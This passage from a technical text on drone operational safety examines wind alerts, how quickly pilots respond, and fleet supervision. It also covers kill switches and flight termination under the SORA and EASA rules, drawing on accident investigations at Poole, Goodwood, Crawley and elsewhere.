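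The same pilots also flew with a software assistant. It displayed a risk score from 0 to 100, sent a chat message when the score changed, and selected a suitable response in advance once the score reached 50. With the assistant, all ten pilots acted on the weather, after 34 seconds on average. The assistant made an even larger difference when a single drone's battery began to drain too fast, raising the number of pilots who acted from two to all ten.

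Dulchinos and colleagues found no statistically significant overall difference in performance with and without the assistant, and ten pilots are too few to measure the benefit precisely. But all eight pilots who missed the battery fault unaided responded to it when they had the assistant. Nine of the ten pilots followed every recommendation, but the assistant's warnings were scripted to match the events, so the experiment does not show whether pilots would have caught a wrong recommendation.

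### Adding up the delays

The example drone from the discussion of returns has an airspeed of 16 m/s and 480 seconds of usable battery. For every second it flies away from home with a 12 m/s wind behind it, it loses eight seconds of spare time for the return. The two human response times above therefore give very different results. The five seconds allowed for turning are an assumption.

| Step | With an alert | Without an alert |
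|---|---|---|
| Detecting and confirming the wind | 10 s | included in the next row |
| Noticing and deciding | 15 s | 67 s |
| Link delay | 0.1 s | 1 s |
| Turning round | 5 s | 5 s |
| Total delay | 30 s | 73 s |
| Spare time used | 240 s | 584 s |

With an alert, the drone can still get home if the trouble starts within the first 30 seconds of the flight. Without one, the delay is longer than the drone's spare time, so the drone would have to land somewhere else even if the trouble started at take-off.

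The drone could save most of this time by holding its position as soon as it raises the alert. A pilot who takes 67 seconds to decide would then use up 67 seconds of the drone's spare time instead of 536. This works only if the drone has enough thrust to hold its position in the wind.

### The Poole accident

On November 19, 2020, a police crew in Poole, on the English south coast, launched a DJI Matrice M210 towards a target 500 metres to the south-east. The wind came from the north-west, so the drone had a tailwind on the way out and would face a headwind on the way back. A weather app had forecast 24 mph at 400 feet, and the manufacturer's limit was 27 mph (12 m/s). The AAIB reconstructed the flight from the recorded data.

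| Time after take-off | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:24 | One of the two batteries disconnects at a height of 81 metres. An alert advises the pilot to land as soon as possible. |
| 0:48 | The drone is 181 metres away. Its wind estimate reaches 10 m/s, and the screen shows "High Wind Velocity. Fly with caution." |
| 1:11 | The wind estimate reaches the 12 m/s limit. The same message appears. |
| 2:41 | The wind estimate peaks at 39 mph (17 m/s). |
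| 6:37 | The drone is 552 metres away and drifting downwind at 7 mph with no input from the pilot. |
| 7:00 | Return mode starts at 633 metres, but the drone makes no progress towards home. |
| 8:28 | The link fails at 806 metres. |
| 10:05 | With its working battery at 23%, the drone starts to land automatically. |
| 11:17 | The motors stop. The drone has hit the wall of a house and come to rest on a first-floor balcony. |

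The software responded to the drop in total charge from the lost battery by limiting the drone's tilt to about 15° instead of 25°, which lowered its top speed. The manual did not mention this limit, and neither the pilot nor the police force knew about it.

At 6:37, the estimated wind was 33 mph and the drone was drifting with it at 7 mph, so its airspeed was 26 mph. It was leaning 13° into the wind. The tilt formula, scaled from the manual's 35.8 mph at 25°, predicts 25 mph at 13°. The drone estimated the wind partly from its own tilt, so this close match is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks. Even at the full 15° of tilt, the drone's top airspeed only matched the 27 mph wind limit.

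So when the wind reached the limit at 1:11, this drone could no longer make headway at that height. Even an immediate response to the first wind message at 0:48 might have been too late for a return. The drone would have started home at only about 2 m/s over the ground, slowed almost to a stop over the next 23 seconds, and covered roughly 25 of the 181 metres. A healthy M210 could still have flown home at about 4 m/s when the wind reached the limit.

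The battery alert at 0:24 was therefore the best chance to bring the drone back. After that, a prompt abort meant descending, either to land nearby or to fly home in the weaker wind near the ground. The drone was still close enough for the crew to see it and choose a clear place to land.

Almost six minutes passed between the wind reaching the limit and the start of return mode. At some point during that time, the pilot tried to fly the drone back by hand and noticed that it was getting no closer. By 7:00 the drone was more than 600 metres away over a town, in wind too strong for it to fly back against, and the crew had 88 seconds of radio contact left. A descent from 120 metres at 2 m/s takes 60 seconds, so the crew still had time to land the drone, but not on ground they could inspect.

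The pilot also switched to the drone's sport mode, as the police force's emergency procedure suggested. Sport mode normally raises the top speed of an M210 with two cameras to 40 mph, but the 15° limit still applied, so the drone flew no faster. The switch also cancelled the return, and when the pilot pressed the return button again, return mode did not start.

### Wording and sound

The drone detected the strong wind within 71 seconds, but the alert did not make clear that the flight should end. The software used the same wording at 10 m/s, which warranted caution, and at 12 m/s, the manufacturer's limit. The AAIB considered it reasonable that the pilot took "fly with caution" to mean that the flight could continue.

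Other parts of the display made the decision harder. The app did not show the estimated wind speed. The screen still showed 97% for the disconnected battery, but it did not show the software's figure for total charge, which had fallen to 48%. Alerts were silent and stayed visible for only a few seconds. The rules also required the pilot to watch the drone, which at 500 metres looks about as large as a 0.4-millimetre mark on a page held at reading distance.

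The AAIB made three recommendations to DJI:

- The apps should warn the pilot when the wind exceeds the limit and advise landing as soon as possible.
- Alerts that affect flight safety should make a sound.
- The manual should explain the tilt limit, the resulting top speed and the battery level that triggers it.

DJI did not adopt them. According to the AAIB's *UAS DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2024), the company replied that the drone was long out of production and that updating its old apps would be very difficult. It did not respond about the manual. The AAIB classed all three outcomes as "Not Adequate" and noted that the DJI GO4 app was still available and was the only practical way to warn pilots who fly this model.

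The police force moved to the newer Matrice 300. Its app shows wind speed and direction during the flight, and a bell icon with a red number lets the pilot reopen missed alerts. A safety clip holds the batteries in place, and the motors will not start unless it is closed. These changes address several causes of the accident, but the pilot must still work out from the wind reading whether the drone can get home.

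A warning triggered by a fixed wind threshold would have come too late for the damaged drone at Poole, however well it was worded. A better alert would compare the wind with the airspeed the drone can reach at that moment. It could then give an instruction and a deadline, such as "Return now. Return impossible in 40 seconds." This needs the same spare-time calculation as an automatic return. The drone's safety should also not depend on the pilot answering the alert. In the Brixton accident, the pilot chose neither of the two options on the screen while the drone drifted away.

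The instruction also has to suit the aircraft. *Safety Management Systems*, from CHIRP, a British confidential reporting scheme for aviation, describes an incident in which the pilot of a small winged survey drone aborted early, pressing "land" after noticing turbulence and strong wind. The drone flew back with excessive turns, a wing came off, and it spiralled to the ground. CHIRP's reviewers thought the automatic return had probably been too fast for the drone's structure. They suggested that pilots in strong wind may need to slow down first, and that flying the return by hand can be the better option.

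### One pilot and many drones

Poole had a pilot and an observer for one drone. Delivery companies want one person to supervise dozens. A common way to estimate how many drones one person can handle is the "fan-out", which, as *FleetScape* (2026) explains, depends on activity time and interaction time. In its simplest form,

fan-out = time a drone stays active / time it needs from the pilot

If each drone needs 14 seconds of attention for every ten minutes of flight, the fan-out, or number of drones one pilot can supervise, is about 43, assuming no two drones need attention at the same time.

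Experiments in normal conditions suggest that pilots can manage large numbers of aircraft. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a study in which pilots successfully supervised four aircraft in complex situations. A NASA working group found that the need to communicate affects workload more than the number of aircraft does, according to DroneLife (2026).

The largest test came from the same university and the delivery company Wing. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) had six of Wing's pilots supervise simulated deliveries across an area of 37 by 20 miles around Dallas. Each pilot worked two one-hour sessions, the first with an average of about 27 to 31 drones in the air and the second with about 76. The researchers used heart rate, breathing, eye movements and other measurements to estimate workload on a scale of 0 to 100.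 Workload averaged about 29 in both sessions, far below the overload threshold of 60. The researchers concluded that the results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse.

The same experiment's weather test is less reassuring. Late in the first session, the researchers replaced the airport weather report on the pilots' screen with one showing strong wind. In their example, the wind entry changed from "16012KT" to "17022KT", a rise from 12 to 22 knots (6 to 11 m/s). The entry sat in a line of similar codes, and no sound or colour change drew attention to it. The pilots were supposed to pause the system, which stops new drones from taking off.

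A little over two minutes later, four of the six had not done so, and three still had not after more than five and a half minutes. One of them answered a question about the situation wrongly in the second session too, when the change was low cloud. Most of the pilots knew roughly when the new report would arrive. Eye tracking showed that across all sessions the pilots spent about 4% of their viewing time on the weather and 57% on the map of crewed aircraft.

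These misses barely affected the main score for situation awareness, which was about 93% in the first session, because most of the questions came when nothing required a pause and the correct answer was usually that nothing would change. A plain text display also replaced the live weather tools that Wing's pilots normally use, and those tools may attract more attention. But the result shows that a pilot with a light workload can miss a slow, silent change in the weather for several minutes.

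Each minute of delay also puts more drones at risk. If flights last ten minutes, keeping 27 drones in the air takes 2.7 launches a minute, so a pilot who pauses launches five and a half minutes late lets about 15 more drones take off. With 76 in the air, about 42 more take off.

### Why weather creates a queue

Queueing theory shows why a pilot who copes easily on a calm day can fail in a storm. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, modelled one pilot who handles radio calls for several air taxis. They timed more than a thousand calls in a simulation. On average a call took 14.6 seconds when a pilot had four aircraft and 13.6 seconds with twelve. Their model gives the average wait before the pilot can start a new task:

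average wait = busy share × task time / (1 − busy share)

With 14-second tasks, a new task waits an average of 14 seconds if the pilot is busy half the time, 33 seconds at 70%, and just over two minutes at 90%. Saephan and Sadler cite earlier research in which pilots' performance declined when they were busy more than 70% of the time or less than 40%.

The model assumes that tasks arrive independently, so one drone's request does not make another more likely. This is reasonable for radio calls from aircraft at different stages of their flights, but it fails when a single weather front reaches the whole fleet.

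Suppose a pilot supervises 20 drones and each needs help once an hour for 14 seconds. In calm weather the pilot is busy about 8% of the time, and a drone waits just over one second on average. If a weather front makes all 20 need help at once, the last drone waits 266 seconds. If every drone has 105 seconds to spare, the pilot can help seven in time. The other 13 miss their chance to return, even if they hold position while they wait.

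Monk and colleagues measured a small version of this queue. When pilots received two alerts at once for different aircraft, they usually dealt first with the one already selected on their display. They took about 30 seconds to respond to the other, twice as long as when a similar conflict occurred alone.

A command to the whole fleet removes most of the queue. In the wildfire experiment, pilots could send all four drones home with one selection. According to a description on Police1, a trade website for police officers, software from the drone maker Skydio has similar commands that let a pilot pause, lower or recall every drone with one click.

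However, the same command may not suit every drone. In a strong headwind, a recall would save the nearer drones, but the farther ones could not get home. Before sending a recall, the software should check which drones can get home and offer a diversion or landing for the rest. The pilot would then make two or three decisions for the fleet instead of 20.

### Stopping the fleet before launch

The easiest flight to abort is one that has not started. Pausing launches uses no battery and does not depend on a link to a moving drone, and a false alarm costs only a late delivery. But a pause does nothing for drones already in the air. To have every drone on the ground before strong wind arrives, the operator has to stop launches early enough for the last one to finish its trip:

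warning time = longest flight + time to notice and decide

If flights last 15 minutes and the pilot takes five and a half minutes to react, the operator needs about 20 minutes' warning. A front moving at 15 m/s covers 18 kilometres in that time. A wind sensor at the launch site cannot give this warning, because it detects the front only when it arrives.

A sensor near the ground also shows less wind than the drone will meet at flight height. A 12 m/s wind at 120 metres is about 8.4 m/s at the top of a 10-metre mast, by the rough rule for open country used earlier. An operator who compares the mast reading directly with the drone's 12 m/s limit may launch when the wind higher up exceeds that limit. The difference is harder to predict among buildings.

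Airport reports have a similar weakness and are less frequent. The pilots in the Wing experiment received a routine update about once an hour, and one report covered an area about 60 kilometres long. A front moving at 15 m/s would take more than an hour to cross that area, so some drones could be in strong wind while the airport was still calm.

Forecasts can give enough warning, but they can be badly wrong at a particular place and time. At Poole the forecast was 24 mph, while the drone's estimates were mostly between 25 and 35 mph and peaked at 39. Part of the gap may arise because forecasts often give an average wind and the peak was a brief gust. The drone's estimate was also imperfect, but the wind was still above the forecast for most of the flight. The crew had some reason for confidence because they had flown without trouble about half an hour earlier.

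One accident cannot show how often local forecasts miss by this much. An operator with thousands of flights can measure this by comparing each flight's forecast with the wind the drone recorded. If 99% of flights meet wind no more than 4 m/s above the forecast, for example, a drone with a 12 m/s limit should launch only when the forecast is 8 m/s or less. Drones in the air can also warn the rest of the fleet. If one meets a front 10 kilometres upwind of the base, moving at 15 m/s, the base has about 11 minutes before the front arrives. Some 15-minute flights will not finish in that time, but the base can stop launches and recall the drones that are still close to home.

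## When should a drone's motors be cut off from the ground, and what if that fails?

A recall works only if the drone still responds to commands. If it stops responding and keeps flying, it comes down wherever its battery runs out. Flight termination prevents such a fly-away by making the drone crash sooner, over ground the operator chose in advance.

### When a crash is the safer outcome

Stopping the motors lowers the risk to people if the drone would otherwise crash somewhere more crowded. Suppose an unresponsive drone is over farmland with 50 people per square kilometre and is drifting towards a town with 5,000. If everyone is equally exposed, a fall now is 100 times less likely to hit someone than a fall in the town. Stopping the motors also ends the danger to crewed aircraft.

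Remotely cutting a multirotor's motors over a town can raise the risk, because a drone that can still descend under power may reach clear ground. At Poole, for example, stopping the motors above the houses would have been more dangerous than landing the drone under control.

Cutting the motors makes sense when nobody can control the drone and it is likely to reach a worse place if it keeps flying. Waiting gives the pilot a chance to regain the link, but a drone drifting in a 12 m/s wind covers 720 metres a minute.

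### How far the drone travels on the way down

If a drone is flying at 16 m/s when its motors stop, it travels about 79 metres further during the five-second fall from 120 metres, ignoring air resistance. A parachute gives the wind much longer to act:

drift = wind speed × height / descent speed

A drone descending under a parachute at 5 m/s takes 24 seconds to come down from 120 metres. A 12 m/s wind carries it 288 metres in that time, which enlarges the area where it could land. But the parachute makes the impact less deadly. A 36-kilogram drone, as heavy as Amazon's MK30, would hit the ground with about 43,000 joules after a free fall but only 450 under the parachute.

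The operator has to fit this distance into the buffer around the flight area, which SORA calls the ground risk buffer. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 Containment* (2022) gives a simple method:

buffer = distance before termination takes effect + distance afterwards

For the distance before termination, EASA suggests three seconds at top speed, allowing for the worst expected wind. For a parachute, it adds 10% to the calculated drift. These are the results for a drone with an airspeed of 16 m/s at a height of 120 metres:

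| How the flight ends | Before | Afterwards | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free fall, no wind | 48 m | 79 m | 127 m |
| Free fall, 12 m/s tailwind | 84 m | 139 m | 223 m |
| Parachute, 12 m/s tailwind | 84 m | 317 m | 401 m |
| Winged drone gliding down at 9°, no wind | 48 m | 758 m | 806 m |

SORA starts with a "1:1" rule, under which the buffer is as wide as the flight area is high, here 120 metres. That is slightly too narrow to contain the drone's fall even in still air. The CAA's *Containment requirements* warns that the rule may not be enough for drones with wings or parachutes, and the regulator may then ask for a calculation or flight tests. Around a single point, a 401-metre buffer covers about 11 times as much ground as a 120-metre one.

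SORA allows people in the buffer but counts them towards the operation's risk class, so a wide buffer in a built-up area can bring stricter requirements. Three seconds is also very little time for a person to act, since the pilots in NASA's alert experiment took 12 to 15 seconds. At 28 m/s, a drone would fly 420 metres during a 15-second delay alone. An automatic trigger at the edge of the flight area could meet the three-second figure more reliably.

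### Goodwood: a kill switch that had no effect

On July 4, 2019, the Australian company Alauda Racing demonstrated the Airspeeder Mk II, a 95-kilogram drone, at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. The drone had four rotors, was three metres long, and was a three-quarter-size version of a planned racing aircraft for a human pilot. About 200 guests watched, most from a roof terrace. A festival nearly two kilometres away had drawn 35,000 people.

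According to the AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), the drone levelled off without a command about 65 seconds after take-off. The pilot told the colleague beside him, who tried a separate kill switch, but it didn't work. The control link had failed, and the drone's software was designed to respond by levelling the drone and holding the last throttle setting. In this case, that setting made it climb for more than four minutes to about 8,000 feet (2,400 metres), into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When the battery ran down, the drone fell, flipped upside down and hit a wheat field at about 23 m/s, 40 metres from occupied houses. Nobody was hurt.

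The light wind carried the drone only 875 metres from its take-off point. It hit the ground about six minutes after control was lost, and in that time a steady 12 m/s wind could have carried it more than four kilometres. The AAIB saw a significant possibility that a stronger wind would have taken it over Chichester, a city of about 27,000 people. The drone struck the ground with 24,800 joules of energy. European rules for the lowest-risk category of flights forbid deliberately flying a drone over uninvolved people if it can deliver more than 80 joules on impact.

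#### The switch and its radio link

The kill switch had its own battery, receiver and radio frequency. It cut power to the flight controller by opening a relay, which stayed closed unless a command arrived. If the switch lost power or a wire came loose, the drone would keep flying. The crew would not know the switch had failed, because it sent no signal back.

Alauda chose this wiring so that a faulty switch would not bring the drone down. The AAIB considered the opposite wiring more acceptable over a cleared display area, because a failed switch would then have made the drone fall within that area. It also thought it safer for the drone to stop its own motors as soon as the control link failed.

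The switch shared a box with the flight controller. A day earlier, that box had been in a second Airspeeder that lost power and landed hard. Staff then moved it to the accident drone without inspecting it in detail. The switch's circuit was built on a prototyping board with jumper wires. An outside specialist found that the electronics did not meet even the most lenient class of the relevant workmanship standard.

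After the crash, investigators found the relay and a power lead detached from the board. Once they had reattached both, the switch worked in every test. They could not establish why it had failed in flight, or whether interference or an onboard fault had broken the control link. Vibration or damage from the earlier landing could have affected both the switch and the control link, and separate radio frequencies would not have protected against that.

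The ground end of the kill switch was an uncovered transmitter hanging from a laptop by its USB cable, and the operator had to type a command to trigger it. It worked in a check before take-off. Staff had tested the control link for weak signals by carrying the control box around the flight area, though without the aluminium airframe that might block them. They did no such survey for the kill switch. The control link was transmitting at a hundredth of the power used in Australia, on a frequency that UK rules did not allow for airborne use.

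#### How the flight gained approval

The CAA knew that the failure of any one of several parts could bring the drone down or leave it out of control. It relied on the kill switch and on limits of 11 m/s in speed and 20 metres in height. At those limits, a drone without power travels 22 metres horizontally before it hits the ground. That calculation didn't allow for reaction time. The AAIB calculated that the crew had 2.1 seconds to use the switch to keep the drone within the 45-metre safety zone, and 4.8 seconds to make it fall short of the terrace.

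Alauda's procedure was much slower. The pilot would announce the lost signal by radio, try to regain it, and call "kill" if that failed. The drone also flew at up to 25 m/s during the display, and at that speed it would have travelled 50 metres even if its motors had stopped instantly.

The CAA approved the flights the day before the accident, without meeting the company or inspecting the drone. According to Alauda's safety documents, Australia's aviation regulator had assessed it, but the regulator told the AAIB that it had made no specific assessment. All observers were also supposed to have a kill switch, according to the documents, but the crew had only one.

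The AAIB made 15 recommendations. They include radio surveys for any safety system that depends on a radio link, and a physical inspection and test flight before the CAA authorises a drone it has no experience with.

### Crawley: a cut-out by mistake

Less than a year later, a police pilot accidentally stopped a drone's motors. On June 17, 2020, officers in Crawley, also in southern England, were using an Aeryon SkyRanger, the model that had crashed in Brixton, to search for a missing person around a pond at night. According to the AAIB's *Aeryon Sky Ranger R60* (2021), the pilot saw something unfamiliar on the control screen, took it for a message and tried to clear it.

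It was the icon for the emergency cut-out. To trigger the cut-out, a pilot holds a stylus over the icon, which makes a shadow beneath it flash red, and then taps three times within three seconds. The flight data confirmed the three taps. All four motors stopped, and the drone fell 70 feet (21 metres) into the pond.

The drone weighed no more than 3.5 kilograms. According to a tool that the offshore oil and gas industry uses for dropped objects, an object of that weight could kill a person in a hard hat after falling four metres. The pilot had flown this model for just over four hours, and not at all in the previous 28 days. In February he had passed a course on the model that covered warnings and failures.

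### A command that always works but is hard to give by accident

Steps that prevent accidental use also take time. If the Goodwood crew had needed three seconds for three taps, the drone would have covered 33 metres at its permitted speed, and the 2.1 seconds would have run out before the last tap.

Requiring extra taps can prevent a slip of the hand, but the Crawley pilot tapped the icon on purpose without knowing what it did. A plain label such as "Stop motors: drone will fall" would address that mistake more directly. So would a covered physical switch with no other function, which a trained pilot could still operate quickly.

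Wiring the kill switch involves a similar choice. A switch that stops the motors whenever it loses power cannot fail unnoticed, but each such fault causes a crash. At one fault per 100 flight hours, the limit that EASA's guidance uses, a fleet flying 1,500 hours a day would lose 15 drones a day. With the Goodwood wiring, the same faults would leave 15 drones a day flying without a working kill switch.

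The crash is the better outcome over an empty display area, but over a suburb it would be safer for the termination system to report its condition continuously, so that the pilot or autopilot can land the drone while its normal controls still work.

### How SORA sets the containment level

In SORA, keeping a drone out of neighbouring areas is called containment. Version 2.5 sets low, medium and high levels of containment. The EU adopted this version in 2025, and the UK has its own adaptation.

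Under the *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, the operator first defines an "adjacent area" where a drone might crash after a fly-away. The area extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, but at least 5 kilometres and at most 35. The operator then estimates the average population density there and checks for large outdoor gatherings within one kilometre of the flight area.

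The required level also depends on the drone's size and speed and on its SAIL, the scale from 1 to 6 that sets how demanding SORA's other requirements are. For a drone up to three metres across and slower than 35 m/s, in places where buildings would shelter people from it, the levels are:

| Surroundings | SAIL 1–2 | SAIL 3 | SAIL 4 | SAIL 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5,000 people per km², gatherings under 40,000 | Low | Low | Low | Low |
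| Under 50,000 people per km², gatherings under 40,000 | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Any density, gatherings of 40,000 to 400,000 | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Any density, gatherings above 400,000 | Outside SORA | Outside SORA | Medium | Low |

A higher SAIL needs less containment because the other requirements should already make a loss of control less likely.

JARUS uses the average density because it assumes that a drone may fly away in any direction. That assumption is doubtful in a strong wind, because an uncontrolled drone tends to drift downwind. The Goodwood drone came down at the edge of Chichester, whose 27,000 residents average only about 340 per square kilometre when spread over a circle with a radius of five kilometres. The festival would not have counted as a large gathering either, because it had fewer than 40,000 visitors and was more than a kilometre away. An operator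 expecting strong wind should also check what lies downwind.

### What each level requires

The UK text applies the containment levels to the operational volume, meaning the planned flight area plus its contingency volume. At the low level, either no single failure likely during the drone's life may take it outside this volume, or the operator must show that it will leave less than once in 1,000 flight hours. If the drone does leave, the crew or the equipment must end the flight immediately. Procedures alone can meet this requirement, so low containment does not always need a separate termination system.

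The medium level adds that no single failure may take the drone beyond the ground risk buffer. The operator must also account for the weather, such as the maximum sustained wind, and for how the drone behaves once termination starts, including the effect of any parachute. The high level lowers the permitted rate of leaving the operational volume to once in 10,000 hours and requires stronger evidence.

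The CAA lists four ways to meet the single-failure rule for the buffer:

- an independent termination system that acts when the drone leaves the operational volume
- a second, independent flight control system that ends the flight in a controlled way
- a tether
- a health monitor that acts when a critical function such as navigation fails

It also warns that outside hazards such as hail, ice, snow and lightning can invalidate a claim of independence. Two receivers with separate wiring may still fail together if both antennas ice over.

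### What counts as independent in Europe

EASA's 2022 guidance on termination systems predates the EU's adoption of SORA 2.5. It is meant for operations up to SAIL 2, for which a national authority may accept the operator's own declaration. In the UK, the CAA assesses the evidence at every containment level.

A draft of the guidance called for an "independent" system. Manufacturers asked whether this meant an add-on unit or a drone in which no single failure could cause a fly-away. In EASA's *MOC Light-UAS-2511-01 Comment Response Document*, the agency answered that the guidance describes something close to an add-on. The other approach is also acceptable but needs a different demonstration. EASA removed "independent" and kept "segregated", for which the final text sets these main conditions:

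- The drone has a separate receiver for the termination signal, which uses a different frequency band from the control link. If both use mobile networks, EASA recommends different providers.
- The termination unit on the ground keeps working if the pilot's normal control unit fails.
- An automatic trigger takes its position from a different system from the one used in normal flight.
- The pilot can tell when the termination system is unavailable.

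The two position systems are allowed to use the same technology, so a second satellite receiver qualifies even though the same interference could mislead both. The termination system is also allowed to share the drone's power supply, because a drone that loses all power falls inside the planned area or its buffer. But a fault such as the wrong voltage must not both send the drone out of the area and disable termination.

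The Goodwood kill switch had a separate receiver, ground unit and frequency, but it would not have met the condition that the pilot can tell when the switch is unavailable.

### What operators must test

EASA's tests have four stages:

1. On the bench, the operator activates the uninstalled system at least ten times.
2. With the system installed on the drone, the operator activates it at least ten more times on the ground, including at the maximum operating distance.
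3. In flight, the operator activates it 20 times at the lowest and highest planned heights, while the drone flies towards or away from the antenna and then across its path. A recorder can register the signal so that the motors keep running.
4. The operator then activates it as many times as it is likely to be used in its whole life, including routine checks.

After any failure, the operator has to find the cause and restart testing from the bench stage. Once the drone is in service, someone must check the system on the ground before the first flight of the day at each site.

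The distance tests address a gap in Goodwood's preparations. The long fourth stage matters too, because a system that fails once in every 20 activations on average would still have about a 13% chance of passing the first 40. But the operator may run the fourth-stage activations in quick succession, which would show little about the effects of ice or months of vibration.

### Does the safety calculation hold?

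EASA's guidance assumes that a SAIL 2 drone goes out of control less than once in 100 flight hours, and that no more than one in ten of these events would take it out of the operational volume. It then credits a system that meets the conditions and passes the tests with a failure rate below one in 100 flight hours:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

The result is fewer than one escape beyond the buffer per 100,000 flight hours. At 1,500 flight hours a day, that would still allow about one every 67 days.

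The multiplication treats the failure rate per hour as the chance that the system has already failed when the pilot needs it. This is reasonable if a fault appears on the pilot's display and the drone lands promptly. If the fault stays hidden and the operator checks the system only once a day, the chance that it has already failed grows with every hour of flying. Over eight hours, that chance averages about 4%, so escapes are four times as frequent as calculated.

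The calculation also assumes that the two failures have separate causes. If one in ten of the faults that send a drone out of its area also disabled the termination system, escapes could happen as often as once in 10,000 hours, ten times EASA's figure. A draft European standard, summarised in iTeh's *Aerospace series*, requires termination systems to be independent of the drone's other systems to limit failures with a shared cause. An operator can look for such causes by inspecting what the two systems share, such as a box, a connector or an exposed antenna.

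## Should the drone or a person decide that it is unfit to continue?

At Brixton, the software started a landing after the pilot did not answer its prompt. At Goodwood, the crew decided to end the flight, but their switch had no effect. There are three arguments for letting the drone decide: it has data that the pilot lacks, the link between them can fail, and some failures develop faster than a person can respond.

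### The case for letting the drone decide

A drone measures its tilt, motor speeds and battery voltage many times a second. A pilot several miles away sees only the data that the link carries and the display shows. At Poole, the drone measured the excessive wind, but the message on the screen was too vague to make the pilot land. A clearer message might have been enough, so the pilot's lack of data is a stronger argument for onboard monitoring than for onboard decisions.

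A drone also has much better data about itself than about its surroundings. On October 1, 2025, two Amazon MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. Workers had put the crane up between 7:30 and 8:00 that morning, according to the NTSB text in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025). Amazon's ground crew had scanned the area for obstacles at about 6:58 and normally scanned again around midday. The first drone struck at 9:49. The text describes no fault in that drone before the impact, so it would probably have passed a self-test. After the first strike, the crane operator had the most useful information about the second flight but no part in it. The operator stopped work and was still assessing the damage when the second drone hit.

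Lost links are a stronger argument for letting the drone decide, because a pilot who cannot reach the drone cannot decide for it. But safety then depends on the onboard response working. In August 2010, the US Navy lost its link to an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter. Its software was supposed to make it land, but it flew about 23 miles at 2,000 feet and entered restricted airspace around Washington, D.C., as FLYING's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* reports. It landed only after the crew regained contact and ordered it down. The Navy blamed a software fault.

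Speed is the best reason to leave people out of the decision. The rotor-speed alarm described earlier came less than a second before loss of control, while alerted pilots in NASA's experiment took 12 to 15 seconds to respond. An accident at Amazon's Pendleton test range in September 2024 shows how a spoken order adds delay. The crew had deliberately stopped a motor on one MK30, and it was flying to an alternate landing pad when they launched a second by mistake. The second drone also stopped a motor, as programmed, and headed for the same pad. According to an FAA account in Drone News Africa's *Amazon suspends delivery trials after drones crash* (2025), a manager recognised the sound and shouted an order to land the drone, which someone relayed to the pilot. The drones collided about 130 feet above the pad.

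Faster self-diagnosis would not have prevented that collision, though. Each drone had correctly detected a failed motor and was following its plan. Nothing checked whether another drone was already using the pad, which a ground system could have done before the second launch.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety from the company Xspark AI and several universities in China, divides the work between machines and people by the time available. It leaves rapid physical hazards to automatic protection on the machine, while people handle ambiguous situations, choose between ways of recovering, and make serious decisions when there is enough time. The survey does not test this division on drones, but it fits the response times above.

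### False alarms

In March 2023, a test drone from the helicopter maker Bell was slowing to a hover back at its base near Mineral Wells, Texas, when its flight computer registered a low battery voltage. The drone began to land where it was, about 100 feet above a large bush. The crew tried to cancel the landing and then to move the landing point, but the software rejected both commands. The drone hit a shrub and tipped over. The NTSB blamed software limitations for the loss of control and listed an overly restrictive voltage threshold as a contributing factor, according to RecallCheck's *BELL HELICOPTER TEXTRON INC APT70*.

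Relaxing such thresholds could cause the opposite accident. In November 2023, an Amazon MK27-2, the MK30's predecessor, crashed at Pendleton when its battery ran out. Drone News Africa reports that Amazon then told operators to measure the battery voltage themselves as a backup to the automatic monitoring.

The best reply to the problem of false alarms is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. If N is the harm from a needless response and M is the harm that the response would prevent when the fault is real, acting makes sense when

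probability that the alarm is true > N / (N + M)

Suppose one flight in 10,000 develops a serious fault, and the drone's monitor detects 95% of these faults but raises a false alarm on one healthy flight in 1,000. About 9% of its alarms are then true. If a needless diversion does a hundredth of the harm that a timely one prevents, the drone should divert whenever the probability of a fault is above about 1%, so it should divert on an alarm. But if a needless motor stop does as much harm as a justified one prevents, the drone should not stop its motors on that alarm alone, because the probability of a fault would have to exceed 50%.

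The Bell drone's software combined two decisions that should have been separate. It made sense for the flight computer to judge whether the battery was low, because it had the measurements, but the crew could better choose where to land because they knew about the bush. Letting the crew move the landing point a short distance would have kept the protection against a flat battery.

### Faults that corrupt the diagnosis

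On December 11, 2025, an experimental winged drone flew out of its permitted area over Salisbury Plain, a military training area in southern England. AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026) reports that the navigation module under test was faulty. The same module contained the logic for switching to other sources, such as satellite navigation, so the fault also prevented the switch. The crew could not restore accurate navigation. After confirming that the drone was not over a populated area, the ground operator terminated the flight.

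This accident supports keeping a person in the decision, but a remote pilot who cannot see the drone usually relies on the same position estimate as the autopilot, so a bad estimate can mislead both. The operator on Salisbury Plain responded by putting the switching logic into the flight control system, which lets the drone recover from a faulty module. It also added a clear alert for bad position data, which gives the pilot a reason to distrust the map.

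### New software, new errors

Every monitor adds code that can also fail. AAIB's *PW Orca* (2025) describes a crash in Warwickshire, England, on March 25, 2025. The Orca, a winged drone that weighed 38.9 kg at take-off, was flying between a farm and a field beside a hospital. A main pilot controlled it from several miles away, and a safety pilot at the hospital end had a short-range controller that could also arm it or disarm it by cutting the motors.

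The manufacturer had foreseen that the drone might come into range of a controller left on "disarm". The software was supposed to ignore that setting until the switch had moved to "arm" and back again. In November 2024, the manufacturer added a filter with a 200-millisecond delay to remove occasional glitches in the controller's signal. It did not repeat the test for this situation, and the filter stopped this protection from working. When the drone came into range of a controller set to "disarm", its motors stopped almost at once. Disarming also disabled the parachute, and the drone fell from 60 metres into woodland open to the public. Nobody was hurt.

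This case also weakens the argument for adding people. The crash would not have happened without both the software error and a second pilot's switch being in the wrong position. The manufacturer said no other operator of the Orca used a safety pilot, and that having one made the system more complicated. The crew's checklist did not require the two pilots to confirm that their settings matched.

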